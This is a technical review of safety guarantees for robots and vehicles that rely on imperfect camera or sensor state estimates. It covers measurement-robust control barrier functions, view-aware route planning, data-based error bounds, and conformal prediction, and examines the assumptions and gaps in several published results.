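This is awkward to use in advance, because nobody can list the estimates that the camera will produce. Dean and colleagues restate it for the true state. The estimate may be ε away from x, so ‖b(x̂)‖ may be smaller than ‖b(x)‖ by εL_b. To keep it above εL_b, ‖b(x)‖ has to exceed 2εL_b. The same argument applies to the second term, and the tolerable error is

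ε̄(x) = ½ max{ ‖b(x)‖ / L_b , (a(x) + α(h(x))) / (L_a + L_α) }

The factor of 2 appears because the estimate can be ε from the true state, and the controller guards against states up to ε from the estimate, which can be as far as 2ε from the true state.

Dean and colleagues treat ε̄ as a specification for the perception system. It sets a maximum error for each physical state and depends only on the machine and the safe set. For the robot and the post, the error has to stay below 1 m when the robot is within 4 m of the post, and below 4 m when it is 10 m away. The 1 m bound in the example is therefore only just too wide near the post. Dean and colleagues also use ε̄ to derive how densely to collect training images around each state.

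The specification guarantees that some action satisfies the condition, but the motors may not be able to deliver it, because the derivation puts no bound on the action's size. For the vehicle on a line, L_b is zero and ε̄ is infinite, so any camera meets the specification, assuming the vehicle can reverse as fast as necessary. Besides meeting ε̄, safety requires the filter to use an ε at least as large as the actual error.

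An existing CBF may fail the stricter condition. Rober, Jia and How (2026) note in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that MR-CBFs can be hard or impossible to find as the error grows. Methods developed after MR-CBFs, such as the one in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), reuse an existing barrier function with a different margin.

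### The Segway in simulation

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. Two barrier functions limit how far it may lean from its balanced position, and the further it leans, the more slowly it may tip in the same direction. In the first test, they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the true pitch angle. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary CBF filter but stayed inside with the MR-CBF filter.

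In the second test, a fixed virtual camera captured 15 images of the Segway per second, and a kernel regression model estimated its position and pitch from each one. The model was trained on 800 labelled images taken over a grid of positions and pitch angles, and the labels had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. From the same starting state, the Segway again left the safe set with the ordinary filter and stayed inside with the MR-CBF filter, which assumed ε = 0.2.

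The state estimation error may have exceeded the assumed bound of 0.2 in the run with the MR-CBF filter. A figure caption gives the maximum error as 0.201 in that run and 0.183 in the run with the ordinary filter. If 0.201 is the length of the whole error vector, which is what the theorem bounds, then the theorem's condition failed during the run meant to demonstrate it. But the caption gives neither a unit nor a norm, and 0.201 may include position errors, which appear in neither barrier function and don't affect balance. In that case, the pitch error may have stayed below 0.2.

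Dean and colleagues explain the safe outcome by noting that the learned model's errors stayed below ε̄ in their data. This shows that a suitable action existed, but not that a filter set to 0.2 covered an error of 0.201. The excess is tiny and probably did no harm, but it shows how easily a bound can fail when engineers pick it by hand and train the model for a different goal. Dean and colleagues tuned their model for the lowest average error, even though the theorem depends on the largest error.

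### The Segway on hardware

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports the first hardware test of the method. A Segway drove towards a wall of boxes and had to stay behind a line 2 m from its origin. A commercial tracking camera estimated its position, while wheel encoders and an inertial sensor supplied its speed, pitch and pitch rate, which the researchers treated as accurate. They compared the camera's position estimates with those from a motion-capture system and chose ε = 0.4 m as an upper bound on the error.

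A Segway has to lean back to brake, and its wheels have to roll forward first to make it lean back, so the set of states behind the line isn't controlled invariant. Cosner and colleagues handle this with a backup controller that only balances the Segway. At every step, the filter simulates the next second under the backup controller. The current state counts as safe if the simulated Segway stays behind the line and ends in a region that the backup controller is known to keep it within. The filter then applies the MR-CBF condition to the simulated margins at several moments in that second.

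The operator commanded a steady 1 m/s, the Segway's top speed. With the ordinary version of the filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 s. With the robust version, both positions stayed behind the line. The robust filter solved its cone program 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer, so the computation is practical for a machine with four state variables.

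The backup controller guarantees a safe action when the state is known exactly. When Cosner and colleagues add the margin for perception error, they make the existence of such an action part of their definition of a robust safe set, so someone still has to check that one exists for each machine. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) later used backup controllers under estimation error and limits on the action, and proved that a safe controller exists within its estimated safe set.

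### What the theorem takes for granted

Besides the error bound, Dean and colleagues' theorem assumes that a single measurement determines the state. A single image does not meet this requirement if the state includes speed, because it shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving. The theorem also assumes that the image is a fixed function of the state, which ignores changes in lighting. Of these assumptions, the central inequality needs only the error bound. The other two together make the estimate a function of the state, so the whole loop obeys an ordinary differential equation, as the standard CBF theorem requires.

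The proof assumes that the dynamics f and g are exact, so it doesn't cover a gust of wind or a worn tyre. It also assumes that the estimate is always up to date. At 15 images a second, a vehicle travelling at 3.5 m/s covers 23 cm between images, and engineers have to include that distance in ε themselves.

The Lipschitz constants have to be valid too. In the simulation, Dean and colleagues estimated them by taking the largest slope between neighbouring points of a grid around the balanced position. Cosner and colleagues found some of theirs by similar sampling. A slope between two points can never exceed the true constant, so any error is an underestimate, which makes the margin too small. A fine grid and a smooth function keep the error small, but the margin still rests on numerical evidence, while the theorem requires a proven upper limit.

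The theorem itself has a smaller gap. It requires constants that hold on the safe set, but the proof compares the true state with the estimate, which may lie outside that set. In the example with the post, the direction away from the post turns twice as fast at 1 m as at 2 m, so a constant that is valid from 2 m outwards is too small for an estimate of 1 m. Engineers can fix this by computing the constants over a slightly larger region.

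### What a slack variable does to the guarantee

If no action satisfies the condition, the solver returns nothing, and the machine still has to do something. A common remedy is to add a slack variable δ, which lets the filter miss the condition by δ at a cost of pδ² for some large p:

a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_a + L_α + L_b‖u‖) − δ

The filter now always has a solution, but, as Dean and colleagues say, it doesn't necessarily enforce safety. Because the penalty is quadratic, the filter uses some slack whenever the proposed action breaks the condition, even if a fully safe action exists. If the cruise control in the running example keeps proposing 6 m/s, and the filter minimises ½(v − 6)² + pδ² with p = 100, the vehicle comes to rest at a reading of 2.94 m instead of 3 m. If the camera reads 1 m too long, the vehicle stops 1.94 m from the obstacle, 6 cm closer than the 2 m minimum.

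Six centimetres may be acceptable. In general, if δ never exceeds some limit, the machine stays in a set slightly larger than the original, and engineers can allow for that by making the original set slightly smaller. But they have to know the limit, which can be large when no safe action exists.

The slack variable also affects the proof. The theorem requires the filter's output to be locally Lipschitz. Dean and colleagues prove this only for the version with slack, which may violate the condition that the version without slack enforces.

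### Planning a route on which the camera sees well

An MR-CBF filter reacts to the current error bound but doesn't look for a place where the bound would be smaller. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that plans a route and a feedback law together over a fixed number of steps, so the machine can take a detour to get a better view, where the error bound is smaller.

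The first stage compresses each image into a few numbers, three for a car and five for a drone. DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, turns the image into features, and a small network reduces these to the final numbers. Training fits these numbers as closely as possible to Cx, a linear function of the state x. It also rewards a choice of C that makes the state recoverable from a series of images. For example, C ignores the car's speed because one image doesn't show it, but the speed can be recovered from successive positions.

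The second stage fits an error bound ε(x), a polynomial in some of the state variables, to the differences between the compressed images and Cx.

The third stage computes the plan. Let z_k be the planned state at step k and v_k the planned action. In simplified notation, the controller applies

u_k = v_k + Σ_j K_{k,j}(y_j − Cz_j)

The sum runs over all earlier measurements y_j, and the matrices K_{k,j} determine how strongly the controller reacts to each. The constraints on the resulting motion are not convex in K, so the method optimises a different set of matrices, Φ, from which K can be recovered. Φ_{k,j} describes how far an error in measurement j has shifted the state by step k. Optimising Φ instead of K is called system level synthesis, the "SLS" in the method's name.

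Each component of an error lies between −ε(z_j) and ε(z_j), so the largest possible shift is a sum of absolute values. If the machine has to satisfy c·x ≤ d, where c and d now describe a straight boundary, the plan has to satisfy

c·z_k + Σ_j ‖c·Φ_{k,j}‖₁ ε(z_j) ≤ d

The full version adds a similar sum for disturbances to the motion and for errors in the linear approximation of the dynamics. It surrounds the planned route with a tube that contains every possible state, and the whole tube has to avoid the obstacles.

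The bound ε(z_j) depends on the machine's planned position, and the optimiser's objective penalises wide tubes, so the optimiser tends to choose routes where the bound on the camera's error is small. In a simple test, a point had to travel from (0, 2) to within 0.15 of the origin in each coordinate. Its measurement error was bounded by 0.02(p_x − 2)², where p_x is its horizontal position. The direct route keeps p_x at 0, where the bound is 0.08. The planned route moves towards p_x = 2, where the bound is zero, and comes back with a narrower tube.

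In the parking test, a camera looked down on a simulated car park with a nearly opaque patch covering the middle. The planned route went around the patch, but a controller that assumed perfect perception drove the car underneath it.

Leeman and colleagues compared the method with that controller and with one that seeks good views but leaves no safety margin. They ran each one 750 times per task, and the table gives the share of runs that violated a constraint.

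| Task | VISION-SLS | Plans as if vision were perfect | Seeks good views, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point with position-dependent error | 0% | 9.87% | 12.27% |
| Car, overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |
| Drone, onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid doing a backflip, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last column shows that a better view does not remove the need for a margin. Planning for a better view showed a benefit only in the first two tasks. In the drone task, it narrowed the tube, but the controller that assumed perfect vision broke no constraints either. In the humanoid task, the error bound was the same everywhere, so no view was better than another. That task tests how the method scales. It has 59 state variables, and planning a 0.6 s backflip took 3.2 hours, compared with 4 to 6 seconds for the car and drone plans.

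The method also worked on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which used its onboard camera to drive around furniture in an office. All three runs stayed inside the computed tube, though that is too few to show much.

Like the MR-CBF theorem, this guarantee depends on the error bound. If the bound is valid, the machine satisfies its constraints until the plan ends. The guarantee covers one planned task of limited length, whereas an invariant set covers any length of time. The car broke its constraints in 1.6% of runs, so at least one assumption failed in those runs.

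One candidate is the error bound, which may not cover even all of its own calibration data, because the fitting procedure allows some measured errors to lie above the curve, at a penalty. In the car park, a bound fitted to 50 calibration points covered 91.4% of 500 randomly chosen test states, and one fitted to 500 points covered 99%. Even at 99% coverage, if errors were independent, all 30 steps would stay within the bound in only 74% of runs. Most runs were still safe, presumably because few errors push the car in the worst direction at the worst moment.

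The other possible cause is error in the linear approximation of the dynamics. The proof includes a bound on this error, but the implementation leaves it out. Leeman and colleagues justify the omission by saying that the tubes still gave 100% constraint satisfaction in practice, but the figure for the car is lower.

They state that the bound is most reliable near the conditions in the calibration data. Moving to a new environment requires a new bound but not a new vision model. In their view, this takes little labelling, because 50 labelled images already gave coverage above 90%. However, the proof holds only if every error stays within the bound.

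## Bounding the error from labelled samples

MR-CBF filters need a value for ε, and a guess can be slightly too small, as the 0.2 assumed for the simulated Segway may have been. The most direct way to find a value is to put the machine in many known states, compare the perception system's estimates with the truth, and infer how large the error can be in the states in between. That inference needs an assumption, usually that the error changes gradually as the machine moves.

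### A bound from nearby samples

In their paper on MR-CBFs, Dean and colleagues write such a bound as

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√n

where n is the number of training samples whose states lie within a distance γ of x. The formula comes from a simple perception system that finds the training images most similar to the new one and averages the states recorded for them. Those images come from slightly different states, which adds an error of up to Lγ. The recorded states also contain random noise, and averaging n of them reduces it in proportion to 1/√n.

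L is the product of two smoothness constants. The first bounds how fast the image changes with the state, and the second bounds how far apart two states can be if their images are similar. The second is large in a car park with identical bays, because distant places look alike.

Suppose L = 1, γ = 0.05 and σ = 0.3, and the target is ε = 0.2. Then 0.3/√n can be at most 0.15, so every state needs at least 4 samples within 0.05 of it. A larger γ includes more samples but uses more of the permitted error, and at γ = 0.2 no number of samples is enough.

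Combining the bound with the tolerable error ε̄(x) from the MR-CBF condition gives a rule for collecting data:

n > σ²/(ε̄(x) − Lγ)²

With L = 1, γ = 0.5 m and σ = 3 m, the robot in the earlier example needs 37 samples around each state near the post, where ε̄ is 1 m. It needs only one sample around each state 10 m away, where ε̄ is 4 m.

These values of σ are only illustrations. σ is larger than the label noise. For m estimated quantities, N training samples and label noise with standard deviation s, the derivation gives σ = ms√(m ln(m√N/δ)), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. For the simulated Segway, with m = 2, N = 800, s = 0.1 and δ = 5%, σ is about 0.75, and the number of samples in the example rises from 4 to 25.

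Even then, the probability applies to one fixed image, not to all images at once. The derivation covers only the averaging method, so for a neural network the formula is just a model of how errors behave.

Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, prove a version that covers every image from a sampled region. They also show why a low average error is not enough. In their example, an unstable system has perfect perception throughout an interval except at one point, where the estimate is zero. The average error is zero, but a reference path through that point sends the system out of the interval, and its state then grows without limit. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) notes that guarantees from learning theory typically limit the expected error, not the worst error over a set.

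### How the number of samples grows

The requirement of 4 samples within 0.05 of every state is easy to meet in one dimension but infeasible in many dimensions. The table assumes each state variable ranges from 0 to 1. The lower limit comes from dividing volumes, and the grid places four samples at the centre of each cell.

| State variables | Samples needed by any arrangement, at least | Samples in a simple grid |
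|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 510 | 900 |
| 3 | 7,640 | 23,328 |
| 6 | about 50 million | about 977 million |

Dean and Recht's bound on the loss of performance shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of samples and p is the number of variables that affect the image. A car's speed usually doesn't affect the image, so it usually doesn't add to p. Halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data for a position in a plane (p = 2) and about 1,024 times as much for a position and orientation in space (p = 6).

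A variable that affects the image is easy to overlook when collecting training data. In one simulation, a car with a dashboard camera followed a path through positions that the 2,000 training images covered well. But the image also depends on the car's heading, which the training data did not cover densely. The averaging method made errors, the car drifted out of the sampled region, and the loop became unstable.

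### Staying close to the training data

This failure is circular, since the error bound holds only near the training data and perception errors can push the machine away from it. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, had already dealt with the problem for machines with linear dynamics. Their argument combines two inequalities:

E ≤ R₀ + S·D

D ≤ ρ + φ·E

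E is the largest perception error during a run, and D is the machine's largest distance from the training states. R₀ is the largest error on the training data, and S limits how fast the error grows with distance from a training state. With perfect perception, the machine would stray at most ρ from the data, and the controller turns an error of size E into a further deviation of at most φE. Dean and colleagues summarise the first inequality as "closeness implies generalization" and the second as its converse. Together they give

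E ≤ (R₀ + Sρ)/(1 − Sφ)

provided that Sφ is less than 1 and D stays within the radius where S is valid. (The theorem as printed has ρ in place of Sρ, but the inequalities in its proof give Sρ.) With R₀ = 0.1 m, S = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 m and φ = 2, the error stays below 0.33 m and the machine within 1.17 m of its training data. At φ = 5 the argument gives no bound at all. The reasoning is sound despite the circle, because an error affects only later states, so the bound carries over from one time step to the next.

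The controller therefore has to keep φ small. Dean and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, with a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and with a method that matches each image against some 200 stored ones. Their robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training data, while standard controllers let it drift away until perception failed.

To find S, they collect extra samples around each training state and take the steepest slope they observe. They then add a margin for the gaps between samples, but its formula contains another smoothness constant, whose value they can't prove from the samples either. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that most generalisation bounds contain constants that nobody can measure in practice.

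The difficulty remains in later work. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) bound the error by taking the largest training error and adding a buffer based on a Lipschitz constant. Jahanshahi and Chen let engineers derive the constants used in their method or estimate them from data, and say that the guarantee holds only if the constants are valid.

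### When the image changes abruptly

Suppose a robot moves 1 cm past the corner of a wall, the wall hides its landmarks, and the error rises from 0.1 m to 2 m. The slope S is then at least 190, and the condition Sφ < 1 requires a controller that turns a 1 m error into a deviation of about 5 mm or less, which means it barely responds to the camera. If the error jumps at a single position, no finite S exists.

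Sampling may not reveal the problem. Samples 10 cm apart on either side of the jump give a slope of 19, a tenth of the true value. If a narrow post blocks the view over only 5 cm of the route, its effect can fall entirely between two samples.

Dean and Recht's simulations contain cases of this kind. A mapping method estimated a drone's position from a camera 40 m above the ground and made large errors only where a tall building blocked the view. In the driving scene, a wall and a statue had the same effect. A method that matched images against stored ones was very accurate at many points but made large errors at scattered points among them, where the matching failed. The 2019 study used a similar method, and Dean and colleagues concede that it may violate their smoothness assumption when matching fails. The vehicle still stayed safe, but if the assumption was violated, the evidence for its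 safety comes from the test runs rather than the theorem.

The 2019 argument requires only the error to be smooth, so it still applies when a passing leaf changes the image abruptly, as long as the network ignores the leaf. The averaging bound also requires the images to change smoothly.

These theorems, like the one for MR-CBFs, treat the image as a fixed function of the state, but the sun can enter the frame and change the image without any change in the state. Engineers can include the sun's angle in the state, but this adds a dimension to the table above, and the glare may still start abruptly.

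### Learning a set that contains the truth

An inverse perception contract does not need an explicit smoothness constant. It takes an estimate and returns a set that should contain the true value. Sun and colleagues train a neural network to output the centre and shape of an ellipsoid. The training penalises both ellipsoids that exclude the true value and large volumes, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the true value but would be useless as a bound.

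They tested it on a quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high. The training data were 5,000 pairs of estimated and true positions. If the ellipsoid fits inside the box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measures again.

The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 runs. With a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which amounts to trusting every estimate, it failed in 9 of 10. In separate tests, the learned ellipsoid did not contain the true value in 0.19% of measurements. That is about one in 530, but Sun and colleagues describe tests of about 300 measurements, so the precise rate is unclear. When they increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, which delayed the images, the miss rate rose to 11.05%.

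Their theorem bounds the true miss rate by the training loss plus two other terms. One is (12L_g/α)√(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters, L_g is a smoothness constant of the network and α is a training setting. The network has about 10,900 parameters, so with N = 5,000 samples this term exceeds 100% unless L_g/α is below about 0.06. The theorem also assumes independent samples, but successive measurements on one flight path resemble each other. The test results are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

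*Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) treats whole runs, rather than single images, as independent samples. It also replaces the single ellipsoid with a union of several, which fits an L-shaped sofa better. In simulation, the share of runs in which a robot reached its goal without a collision rose from 76% to 88% among mixed furniture and from 74% to 90% among sofas, with 50 runs for each figure. The guarantee limits the average miss rate over runs, so it doesn't give a worst-case ε.

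A learned set can fail to contain the true value in the cases where the controller depends on it. Miao and colleagues trained such a set on 5,000 pairs from three hours of simulated driving, and it contained the true value for 91.2% of test data. According to their logs, the true value was outside the set in the 12 scenarios that they could not rescue.

### What testing alone gives

Engineers can also count violations without reasoning about the states between samples. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, because ln 20 is about 3. Zero violations in 3,000 trials therefore give 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. For small N, 3/N slightly overestimates the bound. At the same confidence level, the quadcopter's 10 safe landings are compatible with a failure rate of up to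 26%, while 3/N gives 30%.

The trials have to be independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Three hundred consecutive images from a 60-frame-per-second camera cover five seconds of one flight and may amount to little more than a single trial.

The count also says nothing about the size of a violation. If the 3,000 trials tested whether the camera stays within 1 m of the truth, the remaining 0.1% could contain errors of 1.1 m or 50 m. The largest error in the test doesn't settle this, since the next image may produce a larger one. Dean and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, typically fails for a maximum. A smoothness assumption does limit the size of errors between samples, which is the reason for accepting its unprovable constants. (Conformal prediction uses labelled data to choose a bound with a stated miss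 probability, and it too leaves the size of a miss open.)

### Where the true state comes from

All these methods compare an estimate with a label that stands in for the truth. Sun and colleagues use a motion-capture system, which tracks the quadcopter with cameras around the room. This is accurate but limits the data to a space of 6 by 6 by 3 m. A simulator gives the exact state, but its images are artificial. Dean and Recht use a second, simpler sensor during training, which may be noisy as long as its errors average to zero.

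If the label can be wrong by up to η, the bound has to grow by the same amount:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − label‖ + η

If a camera's estimates stay within 0.9 m of labels that are accurate to 0.1 m, the smallest error bound they support is therefore ε = 1 m. Averaging removes random noise from the labels but not a constant offset. If the second sensor always reads 10 cm too long, the perception system learns the same error, and testing against that sensor will not reveal it.

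The quadcopter's camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised, which Sun and colleagues name as the main source of error. At 60 images a second and a flight speed of 1 m/s, a delay of one image shifts the measured position by 1.7 cm. A delay of three images shifts it by 5 cm, the distance from the centre of the landing box to its side.

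## Bounding the error with conformal prediction

Bounds from nearby samples depend on smoothness constants that nobody can prove from the data. Conformal prediction needs no such constants. It uses errors measured on labelled data to compute a bound that holds for a new sample with a probability the engineer chooses, for any network and any error distribution. But some errors may exceed the bound, and the new sample has to resemble the labelled ones in a precise sense.

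### The rank argument

Engineers start with M labelled samples that the network was not trained on. They compute a score for each, such as |d̂ − d|, where a higher score means a worse estimate. The next sample in service will also have a score, but they cannot compute it because they don't know the true state.

The assumption is that the M + 1 scores are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then as likely to be the largest as the smallest or anything in between, so (leaving ties aside) it takes each rank from 1 to M + 1 with probability 1/(M + 1). Let S₍ₚ₎ be the p-th smallest calibration score. The new score is at most S₍ₚ₎ exactly when its rank is p or lower, so

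P(new score ≤ S₍ₚ₎) = p/(M + 1)

For a miss probability of at most δ, engineers take the smallest p that makes the right-hand side at least 1 − δ:

p = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The method is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data into training and calibration parts. If the network had trained on the calibration samples, its errors on them would be unusually small, and the new score would tend to rank high.

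At 95% coverage, 99 samples give p = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. With 19 samples, p is 19 and the bound is the largest error. With 18 samples, (M + 1)(1 − δ) is 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th error, so the method returns an infinite bound. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* gives the general condition for a finite bound as M ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 samples.

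The same survey tests the rule on a simulated robot that must reach two places whose positions it can only estimate from noisy sensors. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has no upper limit, so no worst-case ε exists. In 500 repetitions with fresh data, the 95% bound held 96.3% of the time with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

### From one image to a whole run

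Conformal prediction has to treat each run as one sample, because the safety proofs hold only if every error in a run stays inside the bound. At ten images a second, a 95% bound for single images fails about once every two seconds. Collecting more images from the same few drives doesn't help, because they resemble each other too closely to be exchangeable with images from the next drive.

One way to cover a whole run is to split the risk evenly over its time steps, so a total risk of 5% over 100 steps becomes 0.05% per step. Engineers then calibrate each step separately, using the errors at that step from all the calibration runs. A finite bound at 0.05% needs 1,999 runs, or about five and a half hours of driving if each run lasts 10 seconds.

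The other way is to give each run a single score, its largest error:

S = max over k of ‖e_k‖

If the new run's score is within the bound, so is every error in that run. A finite 95% bound now needs only 19 runs, which total just over three minutes of driving. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the rank argument only compares whole runs.

Scoring each run by its largest error also tends to give a smaller bound where errors are worst. With 1,999 runs, the first method uses the largest error recorded at each step, so at one of the steps its bound is the largest error in the data set. The second method uses the 1,900th smallest run score, which can't be larger than that. But it applies the same bound at every step, so one difficult moment in each run raises the bound for the easy moments too.

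Engineers can choose the score to fit the safety argument. In the running example, only overestimates of distance are dangerous, so the score can be the largest value of d̂ − d during each approach to the obstacle. If the 95th smallest score from 99 approaches is 0.8 m, the speed limit becomes 0.5(d̂ − 2.8), and the vehicle keeps its 2 m distance in at least 95% of runs.

With a smaller margin, the vehicle drives closer to the obstacle, so the camera may take pictures from distances that the calibration runs did not cover. The calibration runs have to use the controller that will be deployed, but that controller depends on the bound computed from those runs.

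### A bound for each state, passed to an MR-CBF

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, avoid this circularity by calibrating at fixed states. They choose a grid of states, so that every state in the workspace lies within a distance γ of a grid state. At each grid state j they take many measurements with fresh sensor noise and apply the rank rule, which gives a bound q_j. For any state in the workspace, the error is then at most

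ε = max_j q_j + (L_p L_q + 1)γ

with probability 1 − δ. L_p limits how fast the measurement changes with the state, and L_q how fast the estimate changes with the measurement. Moving from the true state to the nearest grid state shifts the estimate by at most L_p L_q γ and the state itself by at most γ.

The method therefore needs the smoothness constants again, and Yang and colleagues estimate them by sampling in their simulation. Their proof compares the two states under the same noise, which works if the noise has the same distribution at both, but their problem statement allows the distribution to vary between states. The method also needs repeated measurements in exactly the same state, which are possible in a simulator but hardly possible in a road test.

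The controller then has to cope with estimates that go out of date. Dean and colleagues' MR-CBF theorem assumes a fresh estimate at all times. Yang and colleagues hold each action constant for a while and pick a margin Δ larger than ε. If the state changes at a rate of at most F̄, they wait

(Δ − ε)/F̄

before taking the next measurement. In that time the machine moves by at most Δ − ε, so the true state stays within Δ of the last estimate. The filter applies the MR-CBF condition with Δ in place of ε, which keeps the machine safe until the next measurement with probability at least 1 − δ. Over m such intervals the guarantee is (1 − δ)^m.

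They tested this on a simulated F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, in a 1.5 m wide corridor with a corner. A neural network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 noisy laser-range readings. With δ = 25%, calibration gave ε = 0.34, and they set Δ to 0.35. In 100 runs of 30 s each, the car stayed safe in 93% with the robust filter and in 16% with an ordinary CBF filter.

The theorem explains very little of that 93%. The car's velocity can reach 1 in each of two directions, so F̄ is at least 1.41 and the controller has to measure again after about 0.007 s. A 30 s run contains about 4,200 intervals, so the guarantee for the whole run is 0.75 to the power of 4,200, which is effectively zero. It falls below 1% after 17 intervals, or 0.12 s. Yang and colleagues point out that one can choose δ to reach any target for the whole run, but 95% over 30 s would require a δ of about 0.0012%,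 and therefore some 83,000 measurements at every grid state. They had 12,500 calibration points in total. A larger Δ would reduce the number of intervals but widen the margin, which already takes up much of the corridor.

The car did far better than its guarantee because every error above the bound counts as a failure in the theorem. In practice, such an error seldom causes a collision if it occurs while the car is in the middle of the corridor or lasts only a few milliseconds.

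### A bound for each run, passed to a barrier-value function

Jahanshahi and Chen score whole runs by their largest error, so their guarantee doesn't shrink with each measurement. Their calibration gives a radius q that covers the errors at all sampling times of a new run with probability at least 1 − δ. It leaves the time between samples open. To fill it, they assume that the error e can grow only at a limited rate:

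‖ė‖ ≤ L‖e‖ + w

Grönwall's inequality turns such a limit on growth into a limit on size. If the error is at most q at a sampling time, then a time τ later it is at most

r(τ) = q e^{Lτ} + (w/L)(e^{Lτ} − 1)

or q + wτ if L is zero. The radius grows until the next sample and then drops back to q.

Let the safety margin l(x) be non-negative on the safe set. The tightened margin of an estimate is the lowest value of l within r(τ) of the estimate, so if the tightened margin is non-negative, the true state is safe.

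Keeping this margin non-negative requires some foresight, because a machine with limited motors may be unable to stop in time. Jahanshahi and Chen compute a barrier-value function B for this purpose. B is the lowest tightened margin that will occur before the end of the run if the controller does its best against the worst disturbance, with later margins weighted by a factor e^{γs} for a delay of s. (Here γ is a rate chosen by the designer.) If B is non-negative, some sequence of actions within the motors' limits keeps the estimate inside the tightened set. The online filter then changes the proposed action as little as possible while ensuring

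Ḃ ≥ −γB

This is the CBF condition with B as the barrier function. Because B is computed with the motors' limits included, a permitted action exists wherever B is non-negative and smooth. With the MR-CBF theorem, the existence of a permitted action had to be checked for each machine. However, B must be computed over a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

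The true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Chance enters only once, when the new run's largest sampled error either exceeds q or doesn't. Everything after that is a deterministic argument, and it rests on further assumptions:

- Engineers know the machine's dynamics, and the disturbances are bounded.
- The measurement is a known, smooth function of the state plus bounded noise.
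- Engineers also know how the estimate evolves, and a known constant limits how strongly measurement errors disturb it.
- The limit on error growth between samples is valid.
- The tightened margin varies continuously between samples.
- The calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable and come from the same closed loop, and engineers know the true state throughout the calibration runs.

The assumption about the measurement does not fit cameras well. An image is not a known function of the state, so the network's output would have to serve as the measurement and its error as the bounded noise. The method would then need a worst-case bound on that error, which is what conformal prediction was supposed to replace. In its current form, the pipeline suits a position sensor with known noise limits better than a camera.

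Jahanshahi and Chen also simulated this case. A point mass with four state variables had to pass between circular obstacles of radius 2, using position readings with noise of up to 0.1 in each direction. The horizon was 5 s, with a sample every 0.02 s. From 500 calibration runs at δ = 5%, they obtained q = 0.0742, the 476th smallest score. They report that more than 95% of runs were safe, without giving the exact figure, and attribute the excess to cautious worst-case assumptions.

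Some of the constants in the example are smaller than the assumptions require. With L = 0 and w = 0.0146, the error may change at a rate of at most 0.0146, but the velocity part of the error changes at the same rate as the disturbance, which can reach 0.14. The limit on the size of the measurement noise, 0.1315, is also below the 0.1414 that occurs when both readings are off by 0.1. Constants that respect the stated limits would raise the radius at the end of each interval from 0.0745 to about 0.084. The difference is small next to obstacles of radius 2 and probably didn't affect any run, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the example as published.

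They also address the fact that the bound and the controller depend on each other. They collect the calibration runs with the safety filter switched on, recompute the filter with the new radius, and repeat until the radius settles. In their example, repeating this doesn't change the radius, because the control action affects the true state and the estimate equally and cancels out of the error. A camera's error usually depends on where the machine goes, so with a camera the controller would affect the bound.

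### Sets of labels instead of distances

Some perception systems choose from a short list of labels, such as "left of the line, turning right". Their error can't be measured in metres, but the rank argument works for any score. A typical score for a classifier is one minus the probability it assigns to the true label. Calibration gives a limit on this score, and for a new image the system returns every label whose score is within the limit. It may return one label for a clear image and five for a blurred one.

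In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) build a safety filter on such sets. They first compute a shield, which lists the permitted actions for each true state. An action is on the list if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps stays below a limit, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. At run time, the conformal shield permits an action only if it is on the list for every label in the set. This set of labels is the discrete counterpart of the state-estimate set.

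In their case study, a simulated wheeled robot stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The network sorts images into 15 states, which combine five ranges of distance from the line with three ranges of heading. The researchers used 15% of 5,500 images for calibration. They built a probabilistic model of the shielded robot from the network's measured mistakes and used a model checker to calculate what happens over up to 30 steps.

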